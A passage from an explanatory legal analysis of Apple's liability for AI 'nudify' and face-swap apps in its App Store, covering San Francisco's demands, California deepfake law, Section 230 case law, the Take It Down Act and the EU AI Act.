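Apple told 9to5Mac that it had removed three of the eight apps and was "in the process of terminating their developer accounts". It was in contact with four other developers, who had to fix violations or risk having their apps removed. This does not account for the eighth app. Apple may have found nothing wrong with it, or its developer may have already withdrawn it.

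Google removed all five apps the city had found in its store. Apple's slower response isn't necessarily worse, because a face-swap app can have many lawful users and its developer may be able to add a filter. But Apple had accepted that four more apps were breaking its rules, and it gave them no deadline to stop.

### After the deadline

The city doesn't seem to have carried out its threat. In *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a letter to Meta on 9 September, Chiu (2026) described his office's recent work on nudify apps as "investigations". He mentioned his suit against the websites but none against Apple. Sherman would have had good reason to mention such a suit, but doesn't in an article published on 3 December.

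Apple may have satisfied the city in private, or the city may still be gathering evidence. A court case would also be risky for Chiu, because losing would give app stores a precedent to cite.

The problem continued after the deadline. *Apple pulls AI ‘nudify’ app promoted in Meta ads* (Mendes, 2026) reported on 18 August, five days after the deadline, that Apple had removed another app, which let users make pornographic fakes of real people. By November, researchers had also exposed the network of disguised apps. The regular checks Chiu had asked for might have caught some of these apps.

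On 18 November, Senators Wyden, Markey and Luján wrote to Apple, Google and Meta. According to Wyden's office, they questioned whether Apple's and Google's app stores could "identify repeat offenders, disrupt coordinated networks, and monitor apps after approval". They had asked for the removal of two apps in January, but this time they asked how Apple checks AI image tools and enforces age limits.

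Apple responded through the press, saying it had removed 28 of the apps in the Tech Transparency Project's October study before it received the study, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026), relaying a report by The Guardian. If so, Apple found some of the apps without the researchers' list, perhaps through reports from users. Apple also objected that the researchers had used older software without its newest parental controls and age ratings. That is a fair criticism of a test of parental controls, but many families use older software too.

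The senators want full answers by 9 December. They can't compel answers now, but their party, the Democrats, won the Senate in November's elections and will soon control its committees, which can issue subpoenas. That gives Apple more reason to answer carefully than it had in January.

### What Apple would have to know

San Francisco relies on a California law that covers people who make or share sexual deepfakes. It also applies to anyone who "knowingly facilitates" or "recklessly aids or abets" them, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report. Assembly Bill 621, passed in 2025, lets victims sue such intermediaries.

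Apple clearly helped these apps in the everyday sense, by distributing them and collecting their money. The dispute would be about what it knew. Apple has known for years that nudify apps exist and sometimes get past its reviewers, but a court is unlikely to treat that general knowledge as enough. The city could hardly be expected to prove that an Apple employee knew about a particular fake of a particular woman, because almost no intermediary would know that. The most likely test is whether Apple knew that a particular app was making these images and kept serving it.

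"Recklessly" sets a lower standard, since in law it usually means going ahead despite a known serious risk. Apple could be reckless if, for example, it received good evidence that an app was making nudes and didn't look into it, even if it never confirmed what the app was doing.

Chiu's letters therefore served as evidence as well as a demand, because once Apple had received them, it could no longer say it didn't know about those eight apps. The city also argued that both companies had known for nearly a year that they were processing payments for illegal purchases. The timing suggests this refers to the attorneys general's letters of August 2025. The city cited the Tech Transparency Project's reports and letters from January and April as further warnings.

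How much those earlier warnings prove depends on which apps they covered. If some of the eight were on a list Apple received in January, Apple had six months to deal with them. WIRED didn't name the apps, to avoid sending them more users, so outsiders can't compare the lists.

More evidence could come from Meta, which shares information about nudify apps with other companies through Lantern, an industry programme. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) and his two colleagues have asked which apps Meta reported there and when. If Apple received any of those reports, a prosecutor could use them to show what Apple knew.

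Apple could reply that providing the same service to every developer isn't aiding anyone in particular. In 2023 the US Supreme Court unanimously accepted a similar argument in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, ruling that social networks hadn't aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the group behind it use their platforms and failing to remove it. That case concerned a federal terrorism law, and a California court might read the state's law more broadly. Apple is also more involved with the apps in its store than Twitter was with its users' posts, since it reviews the apps, takes a share of their earnings and has sold ads for a few that undress people.

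The law also makes it riskier for Apple to keep up its habit of warning developers while leaving their apps in the store. Each warning creates a record that Apple knew about the violation, and Apple may go on collecting commission. An app can break Apple's rules without breaking California law, and some of the four developers Apple warned in July may have committed only minor violations. But if an app makes nude fakes, Apple would be much safer suspending it, or at least its payments, until the developer fixes the problem.

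Grok would be a difficult case under California's law. In January Apple knew that Grok was breaking its rules, and people could still subscribe through the iPhone app. But the law deals with sexually explicit images, so it fits the nudes from Grok's app and website better than the bikini pictures on X. Even for the nudes, Apple could say that people were paying for a chatbot with many other uses, and nothing public shows that Apple's reviewers had seen the images.

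The penalties are hard to estimate. TechSpot reports at least $25,000 per violation and Malwarebytes up to $25,000, but the total depends far more on what counts as a violation. At $25,000 each, counting each of the eight apps once would come to $200,000, a trivial amount for Apple, while counting every purchase in the apps would come to $1 billion if there were 40,000 purchases.

### Section 230 and the payments

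Apple's best defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The victim of a libellous letter can sue a newspaper that prints it, but if someone posts the same letter on X, the victim can generally sue only the person who posted it. Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it, so Apple could win even if a court found that it had done what California law forbids. Section 230 doesn't protect against federal criminal charges.

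Section 230 probably protects Apple better than it protects xAI. Grok generates the pictures itself, so xAI may find it hard to argue that they are somebody else's content. Apple can say that both the app and the pictures came from another company.

Chiu's letters accuse the companies of helping to sell the images "by hosting the apps and handling in-app purchases", so the city is relying on both hosting and payments. Malwarebytes, which quotes that passage, is therefore only partly right to present the letters as a way around Section 230 because they focus on payments and not on what the stores host.

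The claim against Apple for hosting the apps looks weak. In *Diep v. Apple*, people who had lost cryptocurrency through a fake wallet app sued Apple for allowing the app into the App Store. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in 2024 that Section 230 barred the claims that depended on Apple's decision to carry the app. A woman suing Apple for carrying a nudify app would face the same defense.

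The city's argument about payments has better support. In other cases, players of casino-style games accuse Apple, Google and Meta of taking part in illegal gambling. Judge Edward Davila, in the federal court in San Jose, ruled in 2022 that Section 230 blocked the claims about hosting and promoting the games but not the claim about processing payments for virtual chips. He reasoned that the companies were acting for themselves when they handled the money, not publishing anyone's content. In 2025 he again refused to dismiss the payment claims, but let the companies take the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately. His rulings let the players continue their case but don't establish that Apple did anything illegal, and other judges are free to disagree with them.

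San Francisco has used this kind of argument before, against Airbnb. The city made it an offence to take bookings for homes not registered for short-term letting. Airbnb said Section 230 protected it, but in 2016 a federal judge declined to block the rule. The Ninth Circuit upheld a similar rule in Santa Monica in 2019. It reasoned that the rental sites could leave every listing up as long as they didn't process bookings for illegal ones.

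A holiday rental site can check an address against a city's register, but no such register exists for nudify apps. To find out whether a payment is for an illegal image, Apple would have to investigate what the app produces, and courts are more likely to treat a duty to investigate as a duty to police other people's content. This difference mostly disappears once a prosecutor sends Apple a list of apps. Chiu therefore has a better chance of making Apple stop taking payments for eight named apps than of making it run the regular reviews he also demanded, though the reviews would probably protect more people.

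Apple could also dispute the link between the payment and the image. In the casino cases, players say that buying the chips was itself part of the illegal gambling. But someone who subscribes to a face-swap app may use it for jokes for a month and then make one nude fake, and it would be hard to call the whole subscription an illegal sale. The link is much closer in an app that charges for each sexual video, or that has no real purpose except undressing people.

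Not every court decision favours separating payments from content. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit allowed CCBill, a company that processed payments for pornographic websites, to use Section 230 against some state-law claims over stolen photographs. But the judges were mainly deciding which kinds of claim Section 230 covers, so the case is less of an obstacle to that separation than it first appears.

Malwarebytes expects a win on the payments argument to give every other city attorney in California a model to copy. It might, but that model wouldn't cover apps that are free or that charge users on the web.

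### Apple's promises about safety

Prosecutors could avoid the argument about hosting by suing over what Apple tells its customers. In *Diep*, customers sued Apple over its statements that the App Store was safe. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect Apple from those claims because Apple had made the statements itself, but the customers lost for other reasons.

Apple still makes such statements. In its July reply to the San Francisco letters, it said the App Store was designed to be "a safe and trusted place". To win, a state would have to show that this was specific enough to mislead people, and judges often treat general boasts as mere advertising. Apple's more specific claims might be riskier. A parent who relied on a 4+ age rating for an app that advertised itself with pornography would have a clearer complaint, although Apple would answer that the developer chose the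 rating.

Oregon and Virginia are using consumer protection law in much this way against SpaceX over Grok. A drawback of the theory is that Apple can reduce its legal risk just by no longer calling its store safe, which does nothing for the women whose photos end up in these apps.

Section 230 also protects services, including app stores, that restrict objectionable material in good faith. Apple could have used this protection if Musk had sued it for removing Grok, but it might not have been complete. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit ruled, in a dispute between two makers of security software, that the protection doesn't cover a company that blocks a competitor's product to reduce competition. xAI was already accusing Apple of favouring ChatGPT, so its lawyers would surely have cited that ruling.

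### The Take It Down Act and the EU ban

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, mainly concerns people who publish intimate images and the platforms where the images appear. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish such an image of someone without their consent, including an image made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms built around users' posts have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

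X clearly has to comply with the Act. It is doubtful at best that the takedown duty applies to Apple's App Store, because the duty is to remove images, and the store holds the app that made the image, not the image. The crime the Act defines also requires publication, so someone who makes a fake in the Grok app and shows it to nobody has not committed it. The Act covers nudity and sexual acts, which leaves out most fake bikini pictures. Wyden and his colleagues similarly told Meta that the Act hadn't stopped ads for nudify apps and that federal law might have gaps.

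Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that make nonconsensual sexual images of real people, or sexual images of children. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system on the European market or use one professionally, which means xAI for Grok and the developer for a face-swap app. People who use an AI system purely privately have no duties under the Act, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would have to answer under national criminal law.

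Apple's position is less certain. The AI Act has a category for distributors, companies that pass on an AI system someone else has put on the market, and an app store might well belong in it. But most of the duties the Act gives distributors concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and its bans cover launching or using a system. On that reading, Apple does not break the ban by carrying another company's app.

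The ban could still affect Apple through another European law, the Digital Services Act. That law protects a service that hosts illegal material for others from liability only if the service doesn't know about the material or acts quickly once it does. A nudify app that wasn't illegal in the EU in November may be now, so Apple could put its protection at risk by leaving such an app in place after a precise complaint. The App Store is also on the EU's list of very large platforms, which must assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual sales, which for Apple would be more than $24 billion.
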